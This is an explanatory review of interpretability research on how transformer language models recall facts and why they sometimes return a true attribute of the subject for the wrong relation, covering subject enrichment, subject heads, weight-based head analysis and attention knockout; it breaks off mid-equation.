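# Related-but-wrong answers in factual recall: how language models return a true attribute of the subject for the wrong relation

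## What a related-but-wrong answer is, and how a transformer recalls a fact

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. It learns many facts by training on large amounts of text, and the simplest way to test for one is to give it the start of a sentence and see how it continues. After "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the correct continuation is "Honolulu". If a model produces "Chicago", the answer is wrong, but it would be correct for a different question about Obama, such as where he built his political career.

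*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) opens with this example, which is an illustration rather than a recorded model output. The paper gives "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as the correct fact, but Obama taught law in Chicago and studied elsewhere, so that statement is also a related-but-wrong answer.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internals of trained networks to find out how they compute their outputs, have a fairly detailed picture of how a model recalls a fact. We can use it to ask where in the process "Chicago" could arise, but they mostly studied models that were answering correctly.

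### The error, stated exactly

A fact has three parts: a subject *s*, a relation *r* and an attribute *a*. In (Eiffel Tower, is in the country of, France), the prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the attribute. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) define two sets for each such triple. S contains every attribute that is true of the subject under at least one relation, and R contains every attribute that correctly answers the relation for at least one subject. For the Eiffel Tower and its country, S includes Paris and iron, while R includes Pakistan, China and Sudan. France is in both sets, as the correct answer always is.

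A related-but-wrong answer is then an output that lies in S and is not *a*. (Where a relation has several true answers, as with the languages a person speaks, *a* stands for any of them.) The sets also separate it from its neighbours, as these continuations of "Barack Obama was born in the city of" show:

| Continuation | In S? | In R? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honolulu | yes | yes | correct |
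| Chicago | yes | yes | related but wrong, right type |
| Democrat | yes | no | related but wrong, wrong type |
| Portland | no | yes | right type, untrue of Obama |
| Hawaii | yes | no | true, but coarser than the question asked |

Chicago is in R because many people were born there. A model that has worked out only that the answer must be a city therefore has no reason yet to prefer Honolulu. It must also distinguish place of birth from place of work. Theoretical treatments sometimes avoid this difficulty by assuming that no attribute can answer two different relations, although real relations often share answers. An appendix to *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) takes this case from earlier work by Nichani and colleagues and proves that a single-layer transformer with quite short vectors can then solve recall perfectly, using the subject's code followed by the relation's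 code as the vector for each answer. Under that assumption, no city could be both a birthplace and a workplace, so a place of work such as Chicago could never be a plausible wrong answer to a question about birthplace.

Related attributes can rank high even when the model gets the answer right. Chughtai and colleagues gave the prompt "Fact: The Eiffel Tower is in the country of" to Pythia-2.8b, an open model released in 2023, and ranked the next tokens by score. France came first. Belgium, which is in R but not in S, came second, and Paris, which is in S but not in R, came third. On the prompt about the sport Tom Brady plays, "football" came first and "quarterback" fifth. Both prompts come from a small, hand-built set of 106. The researchers made the lists for S and R by filtering GPT-4 output by hand, so an attribute missing from a list may still be true.

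Three other kinds of answer look like this error and are something else.

An answer can have the right type and still be untrue of the subject. The labelling instructions of *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) give the example "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" and class it as an "entity" error, because replacing Berlin with Paris corrects the sentence. By that test, "Obama was born in Chicago" is also an entity error, so the scheme does not distinguish the two mistakes. Its "relation" category is for sentences that state the wrong relationship, such as "Barack Obama is the wife of Michelle Obama". Neither category singles out answers that are true attributes of the subject but for a different relation.

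An answer can also be true at a different level of detail. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) points out that the "born in" relation of a common test set contains both Glasgow and Scotland among its answers, but the scoring accepts only one answer per person. A model that answers "Scotland" for someone born in Glasgow can therefore be marked wrong for a true answer. Chughtai and colleagues excluded prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is in" from their data because "Paris" and "France" are both true completions. Whether an answer is correct depends on how the relation is worded, so "Paris" would be wrong if the prompt ended with "is in the country of".

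Finally, an answer can be true of someone else with the same name. Michael Jordan the basketball player shares his name with Michael I. Jordan, a longtime machine-learning researcher at Berkeley. If a model is asked for the player's university and answers "Berkeley", it has the right relation but the wrong person. The definition excludes this error because "Berkeley" is not in S for the player.

### The parts of a transformer that matter here

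Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; "Pietro Mennea", an Italian sprinter, becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Each token starts out as a fixed vector, a long list of numbers that researchers call its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two updates to the vector at every position:

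$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the update from the layer's attention sublayer, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the update from its multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer. The running sum is called the residual stream. Most of the later measurements are possible because this sum can be separated into its terms.

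An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, multiplies by another matrix, and adds the result back to the original vector. It is often interpreted as a memory. In this view, certain patterns in the incoming vector activate certain inner units, and each active unit contributes its own stored vector.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. An attention sublayer consists of many heads working side by side, and each head has two separable functions. One is where it reads: it assigns weights $A_{ij}$ that set how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. The other is what it writes: a learned matrix $W_{VO}$ turns whatever it has read into an update. The output of a head at position $i$ is the weighted sum

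$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, x_j^{\ell-1} W_{VO}$$

Every model of this kind applies the mask $j \le i$, so a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

The model makes its prediction from the vector at the final token of the prompt, which is "of" in the Obama example. It multiplies that vector by an output matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Any information about Obama that the model uses must therefore move from the tokens of his name to "of" through attention heads.

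Two measuring techniques follow from the sum. The *logit lens* applies the output matrix to a vector partway through the network, as though the computation had ended there, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. This gives a rough reading of the vector's contents in terms of words. *Direct logit attribution* applies the output matrix to the update from a single component. If $u_w$ is the column of the output matrix for token $w$, and $h$ is the update that one head adds at the final token, then $h \cdot u_w$ is that head's direct contribution to the score of $w$, up to a rescaling step just before the output. A head with a large positive value for "Chicago" pushes the prediction towards Chicago. Since a head's output is itself a sum over the positions it reads, Chughtai and colleagues split its contribution into the part from the subject's tokens and the part from the relation's tokens.

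The logit lens is an approximation, and a poor one in early layers, where vectors are not yet in the right form for the output matrix. Direct logit attribution misses any effect a component has on the output by changing the input to later components.

### Recall in three steps

Most later work starts from the account of how a transformer recalls a fact in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023). They studied GPT-2 XL (2019, 48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (2021, 28 layers, 6 billion parameters) on about 1,200 prompts each from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements with the last word left off. They kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. They describe the following process for the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", whose answer is "Apple".

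1. *Enrichment.* Over the early layers, the vector at the last token of the subject's name fills up with attributes of the subject. This vector is the subject representation. For Beats Music it comes to hold material about music and technology as well as about Apple.
2. *Arrival of the relation.* Information from the words "is owned by" reaches the final token. Geva and colleagues located this step by blocking attention between chosen positions and watching the prediction suffer, and they found that it happens in earlier layers than the transfer from the subject.
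3. *Extraction.* In the upper layers, attention heads at the final token read from the subject representation, and what they write there favours the attribute that the prompt asked for.

As evidence for extraction, they counted the prompts for which at least one attention sublayer wrote an update at the final token whose top word under the logit lens was the model's eventual answer. This happened for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J. MLP sublayers did the same for 31.3% and 41% of prompts, respectively. So the three steps describe the usual case, but the models produce a sizeable minority of correct answers in some way that this count does not detect.

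When GPT-2 XL extracts an attribute, the correct one ranks about 1,000th on average in the subject representation, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but first in the attention head's output. This matters for wrong answers because the subject representation contains the correct attribute among many other things, and a later step has to bring it to the top. Geva and colleagues describe the final token as "querying" the subject for the right attribute. Chughtai and colleagues dispute how selective the heads are, and found some that write out a subject's attributes regardless of the relation.

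### The evidence for enrichment

To measure how the subject representation fills up with attributes, Geva and colleagues first inspected it with the logit lens. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the representation of "Iron Man" gave words such as "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". For "Mark Messier", a Canadian ice hockey player, layer 25 gave mostly noise ("Jr", "Sr", "era"), but by layer 35 the list was full of "hockey", "NHL" and team names. The lists can also include wrong attributes. The one for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, has "Thailand" and "Bangkok" alongside "Indonesia" and "Jakarta".

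They built a measure called the *attributes rate*. For each subject, they searched English Wikipedia for 100 paragraphs and kept those that mention the subject by its exact name, about 58 on average. They split these paragraphs into tokens and removed common words and fragments shorter than three characters. The remaining tokens, about 1,150 per subject for GPT-2 XL, were the subject's candidate attributes. A vector's attributes rate is the share of its top 50 tokens under the logit lens that are in this candidate set.

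At the last token of the subject's name, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50% in both models. It stayed well below that at the comparison positions, which were the first token of the name, the token right after the name, and the final token of the prompt. The candidate set is a little over 2% of the vocabulary, so 50 tokens picked at random would include about one candidate, compared with nearly 25 of the 50 read from the enriched vector. Comparing with random tokens somewhat overstates the difference, since a logit lens list leans towards certain kinds of word, but the gap is too large to explain that way.

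Some of the association between a name and its attributes is already in the token embeddings ("Piet" alone suggests the Netherlands), but most of it appears later in the network. When Geva and colleagues tested the embeddings, the best-scoring single token of a name had an average rate of 19.3 in GPT-2 XL and 28.6 in GPT-J, while the average of all the name's embeddings scored 4.1 and 11.5.

To find which parts of the network supply the added material, they set the MLP updates at the last subject token to zero for ten consecutive layers and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Removing early MLP updates cut the rate by about 88% on average, while removing attention updates in the same way cut it by less than 30%. They report similar trends for GPT-J, measured at layer 22. In a separate test, they gave the attention heads early, unenriched versions of the subject vector in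 place of the later ones, and the extraction rate in GPT-2 XL fell by up to half. The model therefore uses the added material when it answers.

This measure treats a token as a candidate attribute if Wikipedia mentions it near the subject, whether or not the token states a fact about the subject, and it doesn't record which relation the token would belong to. A high rate therefore shows that the vector holds many words associated with the subject, but not that it encodes Honolulu as the birthplace and Chicago as the place of work. Geva and colleagues also acknowledge that the logit lens is a poor approximation in early layers, so part of the rise could come from the lens becoming more accurate. They respond that the rate keeps rising in the last few layers, where the approximation is better.

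Later studies support the general picture but complicate the part about MLPs. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the deletion experiment on models from four families, with 100 correctly answered facts per model. They deleted five layers at a time and used a looser measure that also counts near-synonyms of the candidate words. In GPT-2 XL and most of the LLaMA models they tried, the early MLPs again mattered most. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, deleting early attention updates also caused a large drop. They conclude that attention matters more than MLPs in the Qwen family, but this is less secure. In another of their tests, cutting the attention layer with the most concentrated effect reduced that effect by only 8% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, compared with 84% for the MLP layer. They attribute this result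 to the test, because information can take other routes around a blocked attention layer.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked how much processing the subject needs before the model can answer a particular question about it. They froze the subject's vectors at a given layer, fed the frozen version to all later layers, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. Over 2,000 correctly answered prompts per model, that layer was on average 4.6 out of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 8.0 out of 36 in Qwen3 8B, so enrichment for a given fact ends early. It is also spread over several layers. The smallest set of layers that sufficed had about six in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding, and for roughly four facts in five the researchers found a second, deeper set that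 also sufficed.

Their results also show that, for many facts, the rest of the network draws on the subject while enrichment is still under way, rather than the heads reading one finished vector. When they gave the later layers the completed subject vector but replaced the earlier versions with those of another subject, LLaMA lost the correct answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%.

### Why enrichment leaves room for the wrong answer

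In "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the mask prevents the vector at "Obama" from containing any information about the words that follow. The vector is therefore identical to the one at "Obama" in "Barack Obama taught law in the city of", and whatever the early layers add to it can't depend on the relation. If the model answers both prompts from this vector, the vector must hold both Honolulu and Chicago, and it can't favour Honolulu on the basis that the prompt asks about birth.

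The subject's representation can favour one attribute for reasons unrelated to the relation in the prompt. Cheang and colleagues note that Obama's name often occurs with Chicago in training text, and this strong association could make Chicago more prominent than Honolulu from the outset. The relation then has to overturn that preference through the signal at the final token and the heads that extract the attribute. A related-but-wrong answer could come from a failure at either of those points, or from an enrichment stage that loaded a neighbouring attribute well but the right one poorly.

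The argument from the mask is conclusive only when the subject comes first. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the relation comes before the name, so the subject representation can in principle depend on the relation. Most of Hochman and colleagues' prompts have this order. They compared the two orders and found no strong trend, but they had few subject-first prompts and say the sample may be too small. Geva and colleagues found that the subject's information moves to the final token in the same range of layers with either order. This doesn't settle whether the subject representation holds a narrower set of attributes when the relation comes first.

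All the enrichment experiments used correct answers. The closest evidence on wrong answers comes from Cheang and colleagues, who sorted errors from LLaMA-3-8B (2024) by how much blocking attention to the subject's tokens changed the output. By this measure, 1,406 errors depended heavily on the subject and 7,381 did not. For the subject-dependent errors, the subject representation was about as large in magnitude as it is for correct answers, at every layer. For the other errors it was smaller, by about 5% in layers 10 to 15. The model thus seems to encode the subject as strongly when it makes a subject-dependent error as when it answers correctly. But the researchers did not check whether the wrong answers were true of the subject under some other relation, so the 1,406 cases may mix related-but-wrong answers with other errors.

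## Attention heads that read out a subject's attributes whatever the relation

The vector at "Obama" encodes both Honolulu and Chicago, and attention heads must move one of them, but not the other, to the final token. Geva and colleagues argue that the relation determines which one, but Chughtai and colleagues found "subject heads" whose readout does not depend on the relation. A head that reads out an athlete's sport does so whether the prompt is about his sport or his country.

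If Chughtai and colleagues are right, unrequested attributes routinely reach the final token, even when the model answers correctly. A related-but-wrong answer could then arise without any fault in the heads, whenever the signals that normally outweigh the unrequested attribute are too weak.

### How a subject head works

Take the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan is from the country of" and a head that specialises in sport.

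1. The head sets its attention weights. It computes one vector from the final token, the query, and one from each position it can read, the key. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets, and the weights add up to one. In a subject head, a large share of the weight goes to the subject's tokens and very little to the words of the relation.
2. The head multiplies what it has read by its output matrix $W_{VO}$. At this depth the vector at "Jordan" holds basketball, Chicago, the United States and much else. The matrix passes on only a narrow slice, because each head works through a bottleneck (80 numbers wide in Pythia-2.8b, against 2,560 for the full vector). For a sport head, that slice contains the sport.
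3. The head adds the result to the vector at the final token, which raises the scores of "basketball" and of close relatives such as "NBA".

So "basketball" gains score on a prompt about a country. Chughtai and colleagues report exactly this case and call it a misfire.

The formula for a head's output shows how little the relation can do to prevent it. At the final position $N$, the part of the output that comes from the subject is

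$$\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{subject}} A_{Nj}\; x_j^{\ell-1}\, W_{VO}$$

When the subject comes first in the prompt, the vectors $x_j$ cannot depend on the relation, and training has already fixed $W_{VO}$, so the relation can affect the head's output only through the attention weights $A_{Nj}$. It can strengthen or weaken the output, or shift the head's attention between the tokens of the name, but it can't make a head that writes "basketball" for Jordan write "United States" instead. The two research groups disagree about one measurable quantity, how much a head's attention to the subject changes with the relation.

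This would also limit what a query could do if there were one. Turning up a country head and turning down a sport head would help with a question about Jordan's country. But if a single head writes both Honolulu and Chicago, adjusting its attention would not help much with Obama's birthplace, because any change would scale both together.

### Splitting a head's contribution by source token

Direct logit attribution gives a single number for a head's effect on an output token, and that number mixes two sources if the head reads both the subject and the relation. Chughtai and colleagues therefore calculate the effect for each position separately. The contribution that a head makes to the score of token $w$ by reading position $j$ is

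$$c_j(w) = A_{Nj}\,\bigl(x_j^{\ell-1} W_{VO}\bigr)\cdot u_w$$

where $u_w$ is the column of the output matrix for $w$. (The full version also applies the model's normalisation step twice, to $x_j$ before the head reads it and to the result before the output matrix.) Adding $c_j$ over the subject's tokens gives the subject's share, and adding it over the relation's tokens gives the relation's share.

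A head is a subject head for a relation $r$ if, averaged over the prompts for that relation and measured on the correct attribute $a$,

$$\frac{\text{mean of } \sum_{j \in \text{subject}} c_j(a)}{\text{mean of } \sum_{j \in \text{relation}} c_j(a)} > 10$$

Heads with an inverse ratio above 10 are relation heads, and those between the two limits are mixed heads. Chughtai and colleagues call the choice of limits somewhat arbitrary. In their plots for the sport prompts, subject heads and relation heads are well separated, but the mixed class has no sharp boundary.

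L26H8 (head 8 of layer 26) is one of their mixed heads, but on the prompt about the Eiffel Tower's country it easily passes the test for a subject head. It contributes about 1.8 to the score of "France" by reading the subject's tokens, and less than 0.1 by reading the relation's. It is classed as mixed only because the classification uses the average over the relation's prompts. The head also raises "Paris" (1.95) slightly more than "France", and on the Colosseum's country it raises "Rome" (1.11) slightly more than "Italy" (0.96). So on both prompts this head by itself favours a related-but-wrong answer, while the model as a whole gets both right.

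The definition doesn't cover what a head does when the relation changes, because it applies to one relation at a time and considers only the correct answer. Answering that takes separate evidence, from probing the heads and from their attention on prompts with other relations. The split also shows where a head reads from, but not where the information originated. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, Chughtai and colleagues found a head that raised the score of the correct sport while attending to the relation's tokens, because facts about the player had already moved there.

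### What the heads in Pythia-2.8b write

Chughtai and colleagues say their set has only 106 prompts because they wanted facts that the model knows and will state in a simple prompt, with a single correct first token. They excluded answers with synonyms, such as "football" and "soccer", and answers that the model could copy from the subject's name, as with the Sydney Opera House and Sydney. They add that few subjects have many facts that a model of this size recalls reliably. The prompts cover ten relations, though the listed numbers of subjects per relation add up to 93, not 106. They kept a prompt if the correct attribute was among the ten highest-scoring tokens, and it was usually the highest.

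At least one of the facts is doubtful, because Charles Darwin appears among the subjects of "is a professor at the university of" but was never a professor. Any university counted as correct for him is at best true under another relation, such as where he studied.

To see what a head writes for a given subject, the researchers used it as a probe. They took the enriched vector at the last token of the subject's name, acted as though the head gave that position all its attention, applied $W_{VO}$ and the output matrix, and listed the top tokens. No relation enters the calculation at any point. Here are the results for three of the heads, where a dash means that no token reached 1% confidence:

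| Subject | L21H9 (subject head for sport) | L17H2 (for country) | L18H14 (for university) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | basketball, shooting | USA, America, Chicago | Chicago, Illinois |
| Roger Federer | tennis | Switzerland, Swiss, global | – |
| Stephen Hawking | – | England, Britain, London | Cambridge, calculation |
| Niels Bohr | energies, ATP | – | Philosophy |
| The Colosseum | fight | Italy, Rome, Roman | – |
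| The Eiffel Tower | – | Paris, France, London | – |

Most of these attributes are true of the subject, and the head for country also writes cities. For Jordan, it writes Chicago along with the United States, and for the Eiffel Tower, it ranks Paris above France. L18H14, a subject head for universities, writes "Chicago" for Jordan, who played for the Chicago Bulls. If the prompt asked which university he is a professor at, "Chicago" would look like an answer of the right type, although the head has only retrieved a place associated with him.

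L22H17 is narrower. It writes "basketball" for Jordan but no sport for David Beckham, and it writes "court" and "serve" for Federer. It attends strongly to basketball players and less to other athletes. Whether the head contributes depends on the subject and hardly at all on the relation.

Some of what the heads write is false, so a wrong answer from a subject head may not be true of the subject under any relation. L17H17, another subject head for countries, gives "Jordan" and "Nile" for Michael Jordan, which fits the country of Jordan better than the man. L16H12 lists "Swedish" before "Danish" for Niels Bohr, who was Danish.

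The heads' specialities do not match relations as a person would define them. Chughtai and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts from CounterFact through the model and collected the tokens that each head raised most. For L21H9 these included tennis, golf, beer, guns, stocks and wrestling, and they labelled it "Hedonism, wealth, sport, violence", which makes "fight" for the Colosseum less odd. L17H2 raises names of countries, cities, languages and nationalities, along with words about translation and international affairs. A head with such a broad speciality would probably write several places for a person connected with several.

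These data can't show whether this happens with two places of the same type. The landmarks in the set have a city, a country and a continent, and the athletes have a sport, a league and a country. No two of the ten relations give a subject competing answers of the same type, as birthplace and workplace do for Obama. There is good evidence that heads write "basketball" when the prompt asks for a country, but it is an inference that they would also write "Chicago" when it asks for a birthplace.

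Chughtai and colleagues took the ten heads with the largest effect on the answer to each prompt, and 37% of these were subject heads. The share varied with the relation. For the sport an athlete plays, two of the top ten were subject heads, and for the country a landmark is in, four were.

They also found subject heads in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b. For these models, they classified heads by source token and measured the heads' attention, using only prompts for the sport and country relations. They did not repeat the probing or the mismatched prompts. Subject heads have therefore been found in four models, dating from 2019 to 2023, but only one model was tested for whether these heads read out an attribute when the prompt asks for a different one.

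### How high the unrequested attributes rank

When subject heads return attributes for the wrong relation, their output shows up in the model's final scores. The next table gives eight prompts for which Chughtai and colleagues list the ranks, and the correct answer came first in all eight.

| Prompt (after "Fact:") | Highest-ranked subject attribute that does not answer it | Highest-ranked wrong answer of the right type |
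|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the country of | Paris, 3rd | Belgium, 2nd |
| The Colosseum is in the country of | Rome, 3rd | Albania, 2nd |
| Tom Brady plays the sport of | quarterback, 5th | golf, 3rd |
| Michael Jordan plays in the league called the | United States, 7th | NFL, 10th |
| Alan Turing is a professor at the university of | computer science, 14th | Cambridge, 2nd |
| Stephen Hawking is a professor at the university of | CBE, 31st | Edinburgh, 2nd |
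| Pasta has the primary macronutrient of | macaroni, 50th | protein, 4th |
| England has the capital city of | Queen Elizabeth, 220th | Kuala Lumpur, 36th |

The wrong attributes that rank highest are closely related to the answer, such as Paris when the answer is France or Rome when it is Italy. They are weaker evidence of misfiring than they seem, because the network may store such pairs in similar directions, as Chughtai and colleagues suspect. Any component that raises "France" would then also raise "Paris" a little. Attributes without such a link to the answer are stronger evidence. Hawking's CBE, a British honour, has little to do with the University of Cambridge, but it still ranks 31st in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

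In seven of the eight rows, the highest-ranked wrong answer of the right type ranks above the highest-ranked attribute of the subject that the prompt didn't ask for. For these prompts, the top wrong answer is usually something like Belgium, which is the right type but unrelated to the subject.

The two prompts about professors are the closest examples here to Obama and Chicago. Cambridge, where Turing studied and held a fellowship, ranks second for Turing. Oxford, where Hawking took his first degree, ranks fourth for Hawking. Chughtai and colleagues classify both as wrong answers of the right type, but each is also a true attribute of the man under another relation. A subject head could explain these ranks, but so could a general preference for famous British universities regardless of the subject, since Edinburgh, where neither man studied or taught, ranks second for Hawking and third for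 Turing.

These results cover only cases where the model got the answer right or nearly right, because the filter on the top ten tokens removed the prompts on which it failed badly. A related-but-wrong answer would be most likely to be the model's top prediction on those removed prompts.

### Does the relation steer the heads?

Chughtai and colleagues tested the attention weights directly, using prompts about Michael Jordan that changed the relation between sport, country, language and others. The subject heads attended significantly to his name on every prompt. L22H17 gave the name about the same high weight each time. L17H2 varied in a way that made sense, attending more to the name when the prompt asked for a country or a city. Other heads varied in ways that the researchers could not interpret.

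Geva and colleagues' account predicts that last pattern. The relation, held in the final token's vector, changes the query, which changes how strongly the head reads the subject. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of such heads, all concerned with countries, and consider the mechanism relatively unimportant in the cases they studied. However, they looked at a few dominant heads in one model, and the heads that varied for no apparent reason may have been responding to the relation in a way nobody recognised.

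The evidence for a query comes from what Geva and colleagues call extraction events, in which an attention sublayer's update at the final token ranks the model's eventual answer first. These events look like selection because the attention output moves the correct attribute to first place from far down the list in the subject representation, and because the events depend on more than the subject. In GPT-2 XL, 68.2% of prompts had an extraction event. Blocking the final token from reading the subject's tokens reduced this share to 30.2%, and blocking it from reading all the non-subject tokens instead, including itself, reduced it almost as much, to 31.5%. When the final token could read only itself and the subject's last token, the share was 44.4%. Geva and colleagues conclude that the critical information is at those two positions.

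The results for GPT-J were less clear-cut. Blocking the subject lowered the rate from 76.7% to 27.8%, while blocking everything else lowered it only to 45.6%. The final token and last subject token together gave a rate of 34.8%.

These numbers show that extraction needs information from both the subject and the relation, but not that a single head combines the two. An extraction event is a property of a whole attention sublayer, which adds together the outputs of 25 heads in GPT-2 XL. Suppose one head writes attributes of the Eiffel Tower, such as France, Paris and iron, and another writes a list of countries that includes France. France would rank highest in their sum although neither head selected it. Blocking information from either the subject or the relation would also eliminate the event, as Geva and colleagues observed. Their measurement therefore fits both accounts, and choosing between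 them requires data on single heads.

They did look inside single heads in another experiment, and its results bear on the dispute in a way that favours fixed readout. For each extraction event, they asked whether any head's weights already link the subject to the answer. With $E$ as the embedding matrix, they computed for every head

$$G = E^{T}\, W_{VO}\, E$$

which is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The row for a token lists how strongly the head would raise each other token after reading it. If the answer was among the ten highest entries in the row of any of the subject's tokens, they counted the mapping as present. It was present for 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. Head 13 of layer 33 maps the last part of the name of Barry Zito, a baseball player, to "pitcher", and head 3 of layer 37 maps "iPod" to "Apple". In GPT-2 XL the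 mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the prompts, and Geva and colleagues describe them as knowledge hubs. Their strongest mappings are Chicago to Illinois and Illinois to Chicago, Korean to Seoul, and the name Sven to Swedish, Norwegian and Danish. $G$ does not depend on the relation, so a head with these weights writes Seoul after reading "Korean" whether the prompt is about a capital or a language. The relation can only change how strongly it does so.

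The counts are rough because the rows of $G$ are computed from a token's plain embedding, while in a running model the head reads a vector that many layers have enriched. Most extraction events had no such mapping in $G$, but heads may still have produced them from facts that only the enriched vector contains.

### An independent reading of 25 heads

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) reached similar conclusions in *InversionView* without using the output matrix or a list of attributes. They treat an internal vector as containing whatever all the inputs that produce it have in common. If a head's output stays the same across many sentences about Czech people and places, whatever else the sentences contain, the output carries "Czech" and little more. To find such sentences, they train a second language model to generate inputs from a given vector, run each generated sentence through the original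 network, and keep those whose vector at the same place is close enough to the given vector.

They applied this to GPT-2 XL and chose the 25 heads in its upper half that were most often important on about 1,000 facts the model knows. They then examined these heads' outputs on 200 prompts. Six heads carried almost only the relation, when they carried anything. Five carried almost only information about the subject. The rest carried one or the other depending on the input, and sometimes both.

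Huang and colleagues found no reliable evidence for any of the 25 heads that the attribute read from the subject depended on the relation. On a prompt about a player's sport, one head's output contained "soccer", but the head would also have written "soccer" for a question about language, since the generated sentence that came closest to reproducing the output was about the language someone speaks. On a prompt about who owns a product, the head's output indicated that the product had to do with audio. For the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter, one head's output contained his profession and another's contained his part of Europe. They conclude that these heads tend to move a subject's most important attribute, which sometimes happens to be the one requested.

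They also apply this to extraction events and offer the same additive explanation. Their example is "LGA 775 is created by", where LGA 775 is a type of processor socket. Some heads raise the scores of words associated with the subject (chip, hardware, Intel), others raise the scores of product makers (Apple, Nintendo, Intel), and Intel has the highest total.

Huang and colleagues compared vectors by angle and disregarded their length. If a head reads the subject less strongly under a new relation, it writes a shorter vector in roughly the same direction, and the two outputs count as matching. Their result therefore strongly supports the claim that the relation doesn't change what these heads write, but is weaker evidence on whether the relation changes how much they write, which is the part that Geva and colleagues' account depends on. The threshold for closeness was also fairly loose, because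 the generating model produced too few varied sentences at a tighter one, though Huang and colleagues say the pattern held when they reduced it. They warn that heads outside their 25, and heads in other models, could still work by query.

### Reading head functions from the weights of newer models

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) partly answers the question of fixed readout for somewhat newer models. It presents MAPS, a general method for inspecting head weights, and applies it to six models: Llama-3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters (both released in 2024), GPT-2 XL, Phi-2 and two Pythia models.

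For each head they compute $M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$, where $U$ is the output matrix, so that rows stand for tokens read and columns for tokens raised. They then choose a relation and collect pairs of single tokens that express it, such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo) for country and capital. The head's score for the relation is the fraction of pairs whose second member is among the top $k$ entries in the row of the first:

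$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\,t \in \text{top-}k(m_s)\,\bigr]$$

Here $D_R$ is the set of pairs and $m_s$ is the row for token $s$. The value of $k$ is 10 for most relations and 25 in Llama-3.1, whose vocabulary is larger. A head counts as implementing the relation if it scores above 15%.

To check the scores against the running model, they used prompts such as "This is a document about England", which name a country but don't ask for anything about it. They recorded the output of every head at the last token and tested whether "London" was among its top tokens. Across the heads of Llama-3.1 8B, the weight-based score correlated with what the heads wrote at 0.85 for country and capital and 0.62 for country and language. So some heads write a country's capital and some write its language even when the prompt requests neither, and the weights can be used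 to identify those heads fairly well.

The agreement was weaker for relations closer to ordinary factual recall, at 0.49 for companies and their products and 0.45 for works and their locations. Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations. The knowledge relations among them concern countries, objects, companies and works, and none links a person to a place.

The researchers also removed the heads that scored highest for a relation, up to 150 in most of the models. In Pythia-12B, accuracy on capitals fell from 97% to zero, while removing the same number of random heads left it at 95%. Accuracy on the languages of countries fell from 100% to 8%. In both cases, accuracy barely fell on other tasks that the model does about equally well. The researchers chose these comparison tasks because they shared few heads with the relation being disrupted, so the results do not show that capitals and languages depend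 on separate heads. The drops in the Llama-3.1 models were often smaller, but for 9 of 11 relations they still exceeded both the drops from removing random heads and the drops on the comparison tasks.

MAPS found that between 20% and 36% of the heads it could classify had at least one suppressive function, meaning that they lower the related token's score. Such a head might lower the score of "Paris" whenever it reads "France". Suppression could therefore partly determine which unrequested attributes rank near the top, and a study that looks only at positive contributions would miss this effect.

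Elhelo and Geva find that Llama-3.1 also has heads with fixed mappings from a subject to its attributes. They analyse what heads write but not the matrices that determine where heads attend, so their method cannot show whether attention in those heads varies with the relation, as it does for L17H2 in Pythia-2.8b.

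## How the relation reaches the final token, and what weak arrival would do

Whether attention heads select an attribute or write the same ones every time, a model can rank Honolulu above Chicago only if the words "was born in" affect the vector at the final token. Their influence, like the subject's, has to reach that token through attention. If little of it arrives, the model could default to the subject's most prominent attribute and give a related-but-wrong answer.

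### Attention knockout

Most of the evidence on this route comes from blocking it. Let $z_{Nc}$ be a head's raw score for the match between the query at the final position $N$ and the key at position $c$. The head adds a mask $M$ to these scores before the softmax:

$$A_{Nc} = \frac{\exp(z_{Nc} + M_{Nc})}{\sum_{i \le N} \exp(z_{Ni} + M_{Ni})}$$

The mask is normally 0 for every position that a token may read and $-\infty$ for every later one. In attention knockout, researchers also set

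$$M_{Nc} = -\infty$$

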